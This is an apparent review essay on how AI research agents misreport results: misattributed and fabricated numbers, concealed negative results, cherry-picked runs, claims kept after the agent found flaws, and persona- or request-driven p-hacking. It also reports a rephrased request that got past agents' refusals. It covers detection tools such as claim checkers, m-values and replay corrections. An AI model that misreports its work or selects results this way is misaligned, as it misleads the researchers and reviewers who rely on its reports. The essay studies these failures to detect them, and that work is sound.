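A paper can contain an unsupported number because the agent made it up or copied a real result into the wrong place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could tell these apart because Lee and colleagues had released the agents' files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues sampled 256 numbers from 18 submissions and traced each one by hand. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. They traced 158 of these to the right source. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as the result of a different experiment, metric, run or statistic, and 6 had no source in the files.

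Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were misattributed. The sample had disproportionately many claims that were easy to verify, and correcting for this lowers the misattributed share to 81%. The same correction implies that roughly a quarter to a third of all results in these papers lacked support.

One paper reported an average error of 0.045, but in the agent's files that number was a standard deviation from another run. Another reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method, but that was the baseline's fidelity. A third reported that a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the agent's files was a time in seconds.

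Alfaqeeh and colleagues interpret this as a record-keeping problem. That is plausible, but their labels don't record whether the errors tended to favour the agent's hypothesis. If agents credited their own method with the baseline's good score more often than they credited the baseline with theirs, the errors would be a form of confirmation bias in reporting. The released labels and files might be enough to check this.

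The finding also applies only to numbers. An agent can report real numbers throughout a paper and still describe an experiment it never ran. Lee and colleagues found false claims of completed work in half of the papers.

### How the claim-to-evidence checker works

Searching the files for a number is a poor way to test whether it is supported, because most unsupported numbers appear somewhere in them. In the labelled samples, such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that uses no language model and checks whether a number belongs to the result that the paper describes.

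The program first extracts numbers from the paper together with the words around them, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. It then collects every number in the result files that the agent's code produced, along with its label. It ignores the agent's notes and source code, because a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it. For each number in the paper, it finds the entries that round to the same value and scores how well the words match:

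s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Here C is the set of words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words that label the entry in the files. The best match must score at least 0.12.

The program then repeats the search with ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with slightly different values. For a claimed value of 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. To guard against coincidental matches, the program certifies the claimed value only if it scores higher than every decoy.

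For example, one paper reported an entropy of 0.8749. The files held 0.87487 under a label naming the same entropy, and no decoy scored as well, so the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the program did not certify it.

Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, 78 were traceable (92%, with a 95% interval of 84% to 97%). However, it did not certify about two thirds of the traceable numbers. Most uncertified numbers were traceable, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error.

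A language model given the same evidence as the human labellers accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The program accepted 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers. On the claims that the team had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52 numbers, 51 of them traceable.

Across 99 submissions, the program certified an average of 76% of the numbers GPT-6-Astra reported, 63% of GPT-5.6-Sol's and 8% to 17% of the other agents'. It certified only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's, although the grading agent had rated that agent's integrity about as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol's. The grading agent had only two or three criteria per paper about tracing numbers, so it may have checked the main results and missed problems in the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since they hand-checked only 14 of Claude Opus 5.5's uncertified numbers.

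### Does the failure rate depend on the judge?

GPT-6-Astra graded all the papers, including its own, which received the best integrity scores. To see whether another judge would agree, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria. GPT-6-Astra had passed 6 of these on integrity. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12, including 5 of those 6.

Both judges gave OpenAI's agents the best scores, followed by Anthropic's and then the open-weight models, so self-preference is unlikely to explain OpenAI's lead. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with 30 papers the difference could easily be due to chance. No human settled the judges' disagreements, so it is unclear which judge is more accurate.

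The second judge passed 7 of the 24 papers in this sample that had originally failed. If it passed the same share of all 114 failures, about 33 more papers would pass, and about 60% of the 135 would still fail. This estimate is rough because the sample was not representative, but it suggests that most of these papers misreport something, even though the failure rate depends on the judge.

### Finding the flaw and keeping the claim

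Comparing a paper with its files shows that something is wrong, but not whether the agent knew. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how agents arrived at their papers. They built 100 tasks from published research in seven scientific domains. For each task, the agent received information about what was known before the original study and what remained unresolved, but not the study's method or findings. It then worked through six stages, from forming an idea to reviewing its own report. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task, for 800 runs in total.

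Human experts studied complete runs and grouped the problems they found into 45 failure patterns. A judge agent then labelled all 800 runs. The patterns most relevant to checking and revising were very common:

| Failure pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent finds a serious flaw in its own work but leaves the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
| It overclaims and conceals negative results | 78.1% |
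| It draws a conclusion that its method does not support | 77.5% |
| It validates its result in a circular way or with a shortcut | 69.0% |
| Its self-review fails to stop a report with a critical flaw | 62.8% |
| It leaves evidence against its claim unaddressed | 60.8% |
| It sets a condition for disproof that is out of reach | 44.6% |
| It reasons backwards from the conclusion it wants | 39.2% |

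In one run, an agent compared two ways of forecasting a building's heating and cooling load. It reported that a simple, interpretable model had 22.4% less error than a neural network. But the neural network explained under 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that such networks typically explain more than 60%. In its self-review, the agent wrote that this baseline was "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or compared the simple model with a forecast that repeats the last value, but it did neither, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4% claim.

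The simple model might still beat a working network, but the experiment gave almost no evidence that it would, because the baseline was broken. Someone who read only the abstract would not know that the baseline was broken.

The 82.5% figure is less certain than it looks because it belongs to a group of patterns that Fei and colleagues treat as lower-confidence. Human experts found these patterns harder to judge than a plain contradiction between a report and its code. In a comparison on 50 runs, the experts had not marked about one in seven of the failures that the judge agent flagged. The figures also count any run in which a pattern occurred at least once, as the trace study of laboratory agents did.

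In the same 50 runs, a judge agent that could open files and run code found 81% of the failures that experts had identified, while a language model that read only the transcript, in a single call, found 64%. Fei and colleagues also measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge agent reached 0.75 and the language model 0.53. The agent also followed a detailed rubric and had to redo analyses that fell short of it, so file access may not account for the whole gain. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, cites an earlier study by Luo and colleagues (2025) as showing that some failures can be found only by examining the agent's reasoning.

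### Improvements that were only noise

An agent can report every number correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this on existing runs from two benchmarks that log the real result of each experiment. In the nanoGPT speedrun, agents try to train a small language model faster than the current record, and in Chip-Bench, they optimise hardware designs. For each type of conclusion the agents drew, the table shows how often the experiment really beat the run's best result so far.

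| Agent's conclusion | Real improvement, speedrun | Real improvement, Chip-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| None stated | 3% | 31% |

On the speedrun, the agents' conclusions were somewhat informative, but about five in six of the improvements they claimed were not real. On Chip-Bench, experiments that the agents claimed as improvements were no more likely to be real improvements than experiments on which they stated no conclusion.

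On the speedrun, the agents based 194 of their 324 follow-up experiments (60%) on improvements that were not real. Shi and colleagues explain that rerunning the same configuration changes the result more than most changes to the configuration do. An agent that runs each version once will therefore often pick one that scored well by chance and spend its next experiments refining it.

Some of the claims may have been more reasonable than they appear in the table. An agent might have meant that a version improved on the one just before it, while Shi and colleagues required it to beat the best result so far. But some of the improvements counted as real were probably also lucky runs.

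Agents can also exploit noise when they choose what to report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The published technique trains a model on its own previous mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the improvement that the published technique did, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

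Some of the agents' claimed improvement came from selection, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' account of the full InnovationEval report. The agents carried out many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators removed selection that the task did not allow.

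If run-to-run noise follows a normal distribution, the best of ten runs of an unchanged method will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true mean. Averaging over several datasets does not remove this bias if the agent picks the best run for each dataset.

### Is the problem a lack of research skill?

Weak research skills explain some of these failures. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished conference submissions, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Recurring problems included poor judgment about what is worth publishing and a failure to abandon dead ends.

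Other evidence is more favorable to the models. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models design experiments and interpret the results on eight machine-learning research problems. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computation as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

The same model met every integrity criterion in only 4 of the 15 papers it wrote for Lee and colleagues. The two results are compatible because TasteVal doesn't require the model to keep track of dozens of its own runs or write a paper about them. The research problem is fixed, a separate agent writes the code and reports what happened, and a score measures progress. A model can evidently be good at choosing the next experiment and still give an unreliable account of the whole study.

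### Correct answers with wrong explanations

An agent may also find a measure that works but explain incorrectly why it works. Eulig studied this with a simulated particle detector embedded in ice. The agent had to determine whether the arrival times of light at the detector can distinguish muons from electrons. A muon travels in a straight line, and part of its light reaches the detector in a sharp burst. An electron produces a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. One good measure is therefore the fraction of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first. At a distance of 10 metres, this fraction was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons in the runs of the three agents described below.

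Five agents received no hint about what to measure, and none settled on this measure. Three calculated the fraction of photons that arrived in the first 20% to 25% of each event's own time span. At 10 metres this fraction was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper initial burst, when in fact muons do. Electron events contain many more photons, so a few late arrivals stretch the time span, and most of the light falls into its first quarter. At 25 metres the difference disappeared. None of the agents tested their explanation by counting photons in a window of fixed length, which they could have done with the data they already had.

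In another condition, Eulig gave five agents a background section that contained a false claim about the burst. All five checked and rejected the claim. One then chose a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, and justified it by a geometric effect of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own data showed a total spread of only 6.73 nanoseconds. Xiao and Yu tested whether agents can resist a user's wrong suggestion, and this case shows that an agent may do so without examining its own ideas as carefully.

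Eulig found wrong explanations of this kind in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 runs with two other models. In five of the 20 runs, the model had received the correct measure and the physics behind it, so 4 of 15 is a fairer rate. These are too few runs to estimate reliably how common the problem is.

Five other agents had to follow a procedure that included challenging their own conclusions, and none of them made this error. However, three of the five resorted to counting photons, which requires no theory about timing. An agent that offers no explanation can't be marked as having a wrong one under Eulig's scoring, so the procedure may have led agents to avoid giving explanations rather than to give better ones.

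### Four kinds of failure

These studies found four kinds of failure, and a check that exposes one will often miss the others.

| Failure | What the agent's record contains | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | No run or code behind the claim | Looking for the run or code |
| Misattribution | The reported number, but from another run or metric | Tracing each number to its source |
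| Selection | Many runs, of which the paper reports the best | Counting all the runs and repeating the chosen one |
| Overinterpretation | Numbers that match the paper but don't justify its conclusion | A new test that the conclusion could fail |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that agents should insert numbers directly from their result files instead of retyping them. This would prevent most misattribution, but it would not stop an agent from choosing which results to report. Suppose an agent trains a model with 20 random seeds and reports the best score as its result. Their program could correctly certify that number, because it comes from the run that the paper describes. Detecting the selection requires a record of the other 19 runs, and the scaffold has to keep that record, since the agent could otherwise leave them out.

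Overinterpretation is harder to catch, because the paper can match the files completely. Fei and colleagues suggest that if the agent has already noticed the flaw, as in the heating and cooling study, the system could withhold the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. This doesn't work when the agent never considers another explanation. For those cases, Eulig proposes testing the claim under conditions that the agent did not use as evidence. An agent that has studied its measure only at 10 metres, for example, would have to predict what happens at 25 metres and then run the simulation.

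## What happens when an agent can choose among many analyses?

Agents that can choose among many defensible analyses can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Reviewers who see only the chosen analysis usually find nothing wrong with it. In an experiment from July 2026, agents with opposing political beliefs reported opposing effects of immigration, much as human researchers had. Some newer models ignore such beliefs but still tend to pick a significant result when a user asks for a compelling finding.

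### Human teams on the same data

Fa and Culjak's two agents analyzed the same health survey and reached different results because they made different, defensible choices. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called such a set of choices a garden of forking paths. Many-analyst studies measure how these choices affect results by giving independent teams the same data and question.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes two of these studies. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and the estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

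Borjas and Breznau later compared the immigration results with the researchers' own views. Researchers with anti-immigration views tended to find that immigration lowers support for the welfare state, and those with pro-immigration views tended to find the opposite. But these views weren't randomly assigned, and the teams' discarded analyses were mostly invisible. Experimenters who use agents can assign the views and log every analysis.

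### Agents with opposing beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) wrote two opposing personas for each of four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for welfare, how coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. Each persona was a short description of a scientist's beliefs, included in the agent's instructions. They also told every agent to analyse the data rigorously, and none of the personas specified a result to reach.

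Twenty agents worked under each persona, for 160 runs in total. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and could see all its earlier results. It then chose one of the 100 results as its main finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

For the immigration question, the effect is the change in support for welfare when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Human researchers' estimates on the two sides had differed by 2.8 percentage points on average. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap before rounding. Opposing personas also produced diverging results on the other three questions. On immigration, the gap remained when the team switched to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and when it told all agents in advance which quantity to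 estimate.

The team then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups of agents still differed by 0.8 points. The shuffled data contained only chance patterns, and agents on each side found some that suited them. Honest disagreement about an ambiguous pattern could explain the gap on the real data, but not the gap on the shuffled data.

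The agents' gap was even larger in statistical significance. Miao and colleagues report that the two groups' average z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) differed by 5.7 among the agents and 0.6 among the human researchers. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, read a difference of 4.2 from a figure in Miao and colleagues' paper, which would still be seven times the human difference.

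### Exploration and selection

In the first round, agents with opposing personas found nearly the same effects. The gap between their results widened in later rounds, as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next. It widened again when they chose their main finding, which agreed with the assigned belief more than the average tenth-round analysis did. Miao and colleagues call these two steps exploration and selection, and both contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

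The choice of immigration measure shows how exploration could favour one side. An analyst can use the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) or the flow (how many people are moving). Analyses that used stocks mostly gave negative effects, and those that used flows were more likely to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using flows and 0.62 times the odds of using stocks. Both measures are defensible, so a reader who saw only one of these analyses would have no reason to object.

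Agents also interpreted the same result differently. Two of them ran essentially the same regression and got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded "consistently negative" effects. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to compare each country only with itself over time.

That objection is reasonable, and the remedy did not favour the agent that proposed it, since analyses of that kind were more likely to give negative effects. The problem is that the agents did not scrutinise the same number equally. An agent that looks for bugs only after an unwelcome result makes a similar mistake.

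### Why the reviewers did not notice

A review agent built on a different model, GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86%). Researchers with PhD-level statistical training also reviewed 40 of these analyses, three researchers to each, without knowing that an AI had produced them. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 (78%). The AI reviewer passed analyses from the opposing personas at similar rates, so neither side was simply doing worse work.

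The reviewers judged whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis, using a structured summary of its data, model and controls. The summary left out the other 99 analyses from the same run, so a reviewer could judge the analysis correctly and still have no way of knowing that the agent had chosen it for its result.

The pass rates do not show that the analyses were good. Another agent had checked each analysis for major errors and repaired faulty inference before the final review. The human reviewers also agreed only weakly with one another. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, while a reviewer that passed everything would have matched it on 31.

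### The m-value and the Agentic Bootstrap

A p-value takes the analysis as given and asks how often chance alone would produce data at least this extreme. Miao and colleagues propose a second number, the m-value (short for "multiverse value"), which takes the data as given and asks how extreme the result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run:

m(t₀) = 2 × min{ Pr[T(A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(A) ≥ t₀] }

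Here t₀ is the reported result, such as a z-statistic. A is an analysis drawn at random from the reasonable ones, and T(A) is the result of running A on the same data. Doubling the smaller share makes the measure two-sided, as with an ordinary p-value.

Nobody can list all the reasonable analyses, so the team estimates the m-value with a procedure called the Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs about the question, and the team adds a neutral one.
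2. Several agents work under each persona, and the system logs every analysis they fit, including those they discard.
3. Agents repair and review the logged analyses, and discard those with major methodological errors.
4. The share of the remaining analyses that are at least as extreme as the reported result, in the same direction, is doubled to give the m-value.

Suppose this leaves 200 analyses, and a paper reports z = 2.4. If 4 of the 200 have a z-statistic of 2.4 or higher, then m = 2 × 4/200 = 0.04. The paper's result is significant (p = 0.016), but few of the other analyses give a z-statistic that high.

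For the immigration question, 60 runs produced over 6,000 analyses for about $100, and 4,392 passed the review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of z-statistics ranged from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could yield a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one.

Miao and colleagues then computed m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the teams had chosen at random from the agents' analyses, 5% of their analyses would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' and 16.7% of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective reporting by the human teams.

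### An unusual analysis can be the right one

Human researchers' results may also fall in the tails because they use methods that agents seldom try. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that no agent analysis used. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compared newer agents with human teams on the same question and found similar differences. A quarter of the human teams used multilevel models of countries and years, compared with 5% of Claude Code runs and no Codex runs. Agents also chose from a narrower range of country samples.

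The m-value also depends on the personas. In the example above, suppose the team adds a persona with stronger views, whose agents contribute 100 more analyses, and 20 of these have a z-statistic of at least 2.4. The m-value rises from 0.04 to 2 × 24/300 = 0.16, although the data and the reported analysis are the same. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their reference set with Codex, the new and original sets agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. This suggests that the m-value does not depend heavily on the choice of agent, but it does not test a different set of personas.

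More fundamentally, the procedure gives equal weight to every analysis that passes review. Suppose 98 of 100 analyses overlook a confounder, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. The other two adjust for it and give the two lowest estimates. Both have an m-value of 0.04 or less, so the procedure flags the only sound analyses as extreme. A small m-value is a good reason to ask why someone chose an unusual analysis, but they may have chosen it because it was better.

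### Replaying the agent to correct its p-value

An analysis can also be typical even when the agent selected it for its result. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, the immigration data and a request from a fictional pro-immigration think tank for its "most compelling finding". The agent tried six outcomes, and all six gave negative estimates. It reported the one about government support for unemployed people because that had "the clearest negative estimate", with p = 0.0123. The reported analysis was unremarkable among 811 analyses from agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral instructions, with an m-value of 0.23.

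To test whether the agent had chosen its analysis because of the result, the team reran the agent on smaller datasets, each with 16 of the 46 countries. They first ran the agent's original code on each dataset and checked whether the p-value was 0.0123 or lower. They then let a fresh agent choose an analysis on 500 datasets that met this threshold and 500 that did not. The agent chose the original analysis 79 times in the first group and 32 times in the second.

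With p as the reported p-value, and a and b as the rates at which the agent chose the same analysis in the favourable and unfavourable datasets, the corrected p-value is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Here a = 79/500 = 0.158 and b = 32/500 = 0.064, which gives a corrected p-value of about 0.03. The finding stayed significant even though the agent had chosen its analysis based on the result.

The correction matters more when there is no real effect. The team simulated a job-support programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6-Luna reported p ≤ 0.05 in 97 of 99 datasets. After the correction, 5.1% of the findings remained significant, close to the 5% false-positive rate of a valid test. In the same kind of simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%.

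The correction needs hundreds of extra agent runs for each finding, and it misses some real effects. In a simulation, the corrected test detected a real effect about half the time, while a test fixed in advance would have detected it 79% of the time. The correction also assumes that agents accurately describe the analyses they ran. That may often be false, since many of the papers that Lee and colleagues checked did not match their code.

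### Agents that resist pressure

Other studies found agents much harder to steer. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question to Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and to Codex with GPT-5.5, and ran each agent 20 times under each of three sets of instructions. In one set, they told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. This changed the agents' methods somewhat, but not their average estimates, and the changes in their conclusions were small enough to be due to chance.

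In another set of runs, the agents were told to try alternative defensible analyses and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. The table compares these runs with runs under ordinary instructions.

| Agent and instructions | Average share of estimates significantly negative | Runs concluding that the hypothesis was supported (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary | 18.7% | 2 |
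| Claude Code, told to confirm | 26.0% | 18 |
| Codex, ordinary | 23.4% | 3 |
| Codex, told to confirm | 24.7% | 5 |

Claude Code's estimates changed little, but its conclusions reversed. The paper attributes this to a lack of explicit decision rules, such as "supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant". Eleven of Claude Code's plans had such a rule under ordinary instructions, and eight did when it was told to confirm.

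That can only be part of the explanation. Even if all 12 runs without a rule had supported the hypothesis, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have supported it too. Under ordinary instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule supported it. The paper describes three runs in which the agent loosened its criterion, for instance by using a count of estimates instead of the test that its main analysis called for. Writing down a rule evidently does not help much if the agent can write a lenient one or depart from it.

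The study also examined whether agents would make research more uniform. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code fitted nearly three times as many models as Codex. Fitting more models did not stop Claude Code from drawing the conclusion it had been told to look for.

A companion study, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), found a similar weakness in agents that rerun published analyses. When instructions favoured the published result, overall accuracy held steady or improved. But on tasks where the right answer was to report that data or code were missing, Claude Code's accuracy fell from 100% to 70% and Codex's from 90% to 60%.

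Asher and colleagues (2026) tested both coding agents on four political-science datasets whose published results were null or nearly null. According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the estimates stayed stable under ordinary pressure, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results, treating them as misconduct. A less direct request got past the refusal and led the agents to search systematically through alternative models. The estimates were inflated most where the study design left the most room for choice.

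Bertran and colleagues also found that telling agents a hypothesis was plausible or implausible affected their conclusions modestly, while encouraging them to search for support, even by p-hacking, had a larger effect. They ran almost 5,000 analyses with four older models on three datasets, including the one on red cards. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher among those encouraged to search for support than among those told it was implausible.

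In that study, an AI auditor read each run's full trace. It rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement to search and 23% of those with neutral instructions. The auditor had more misconduct to find than Miao and colleagues' reviewers did, so the comparison between them is not exact, but it suggests that a trace can reveal selection that a summary hides. The instructions affected the conclusions even among the runs that passed.

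### Changes of fact and changes of tone

A model can also misreport an analysis it did not choose. Balani and Panda gave a model fixed summaries of statistical results and varied how they asked for an interpretation. They collected 480 responses, 30 for each combination of four datasets and four requests. Another language model judged whether each response made a wrong claim about the data and whether its tone was slanted.

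At most 13% of the responses to any dataset made a wrong claim when the request was neutral or asked for honesty. The table shows the results for requests to find only weaknesses ("critical") or to build the strongest positive case ("supportive").

| What the data showed | Critical: wrong claim | Critical: slanted tone | Supportive: wrong claim | Supportive: slanted tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 97% | 100% | 3% | 47% |
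| An apparent effect due to a confounder | 0% | 83% | 0% | 13% |
| No effect, in a large sample | 7% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| No clear effect, in a small sample | 70% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

When asked to be critical, the model dismissed a real effect in 29 of 30 responses, citing problems such as the sample size or the suspicious uniformity of the results. An agent asked to attack its own findings will probably do some of this too. If a reviewer rejects real effects almost every time, its rejection of an effect is little evidence that the effect is false.

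The supportive request produced a less obvious error. The sample was too small to show whether there was an effect. Most responses did not claim an effect, but they presented the result as a credible finding that there was none, which the data could not show either.

The judge was supposed to mark a slanted tone only when the claim itself was essentially correct, but it marked both a wrong claim and a slanted tone in nearly all the critical responses to a real effect. The figures for wrong claims are therefore easier to interpret than those for tone.

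### What may reconcile the findings

Newer models account for some of the difference. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with Miao and colleagues' instructions and a corrected version of the data. With Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one, which is close to the original result. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant effect that matched its persona.

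GPT-6-Luna also found a significant effect in 97 of 99 datasets that contained none. It ignored an assigned belief, but it selected heavily among its results when a user asked for a compelling finding. In the think-tank example, it reported a negative effect of immigration to a pro-immigration client because that was the clearest result it had. Testing an agent only for political bias would miss this kind of selection.

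The studies also measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, so the average would not change if an agent fitted 50 models and based its conclusion on the few most favourable ones. Miao and colleagues recorded the one analysis that the agent chose. The reversal in Claude Code's conclusions may therefore be the same selection, appearing at a later step. That explanation does not account for why Miao and colleagues' agents diverged before they had chosen anything.

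The instructions each study gave its agents may explain that. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief once, while Miao and colleagues reminded the agents of their perspective at the start of every round and required them to vary their methods. An agent that has to produce 100 different analyses with its belief in mind has more opportunities to favour it.

An agent's freedom to choose its analysis seems to matter too, as Asher and colleagues found. But Miao and colleagues still saw a gap after fixing the quantity to be estimated, so fixing that one choice is not enough, and preregistration would have to cover the others. To separate these explanations, an experiment could test the same agents on the same data with a stated belief, an instruction to confirm, or a request for a compelling finding, and record every analysis they run, which one they choose, and what they conclude from it.

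## Does committing to a plan in advance help, for human scientists and for agents?

Committing to a plan in advance probably reduces false positives among human scientists, as long as the plan is detailed and the researchers follow it. Most of the evidence compares different groups of studies, so it cannot show how large the effect is. No study seems to have tested whether this works for autonomous research agents, which can get around a plan more easily than people.

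### What a plan does to the error rate

Human scientists can commit to a plan by preregistering it. In a Registered Report, a journal also reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the study begins. The psychologist Chris Chambers proposed this format in 2013, though Maziarz notes in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that it resembles an earlier practice in parapsychology.

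At a significance threshold (α) of 5%, a plan that allows only one analysis of a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of producing a false positive, compared with 40% for ten independent analyses. *The Certainty Bound* states as a corollary that with exactly one committed analysis, the real false positive rate equals α, however strongly journals prefer positive results. If researchers follow the plan only partly, it in effect allows several analyses, and the rate rises again.

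A Registered Report also removes publication bias, because the journal has already accepted the paper and cannot reject it for a null result.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the main result a trial sets out to measure, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

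None of the earlier trials were registered before publication, whereas all the later ones were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that required researchers to name their primary outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin reason that, without registration, almost half of them might have reported a positive result.

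Registration and publication date coincide completely in this sample, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Kaplan and Irvin found that about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%), so tougher comparisons probably don't explain the difference. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. They say that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

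The outcomes that trials measured also changed. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which are usually easier to shift than the number of deaths or heart attacks. Only four of the later trials used measures like these. This can explain only part of the decline, because success also became rarer among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events. By a rough sort of the paper's list, 7 of 14 such trials succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

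### Psychology and economics

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 standard psychology papers that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis in each paper had a positive result in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

P-hacking may not account for all of that difference. Journals that prefer positive results also selected the standard papers, and researchers may choose a Registered Report for hypotheses they doubt.

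Ordinary preregistration comes without the journal's promise to publish, and the evidence for it is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones, matched by topic and year. On average, 69% of the results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. But the preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 people versus 116), and more of them based their sample size on a power analysis (55% versus 23%).

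The team counted results differently in the two groups, so the groups may differ despite their similar percentages. In the preregistered studies, it counted only results that matched a preregistered hypothesis. In the others, it counted nearly every result in the results section, including minor ones, which probably lowered the share of positive results in that group. Two earlier comparisons that van den Akker and colleagues review found a lower share of positive results among preregistered studies (64% compared with 79%, and 48% compared with 66%), but those samples included Registered Reports.

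| Study | What the researchers committed to | Positive results with the commitment | Positive results without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and Irvin | A registered primary outcome | 8% | 57% |
| Scheel and colleagues | A Registered Report | 44% | 96% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | A preregistration | 69% | 68% |

Evidence from economics suggests that preregistration might do little without a complete pre-analysis plan, which sets out the hypotheses and how the researchers will test them. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) studied randomised trials from 15 leading economics journals. The working-paper version covers 15,992 test statistics from 2018 to 2021. Preregistered studies had much the same pattern of test statistics as unregistered ones, but studies with a complete pre-analysis plan had significantly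 less p-hacking.

Many registrations had no such plan, or had one too vague to constrain the analysis. This fits the arithmetic above, because researchers who register a topic but leave the analysis open can try as many analyses as they could without registering.

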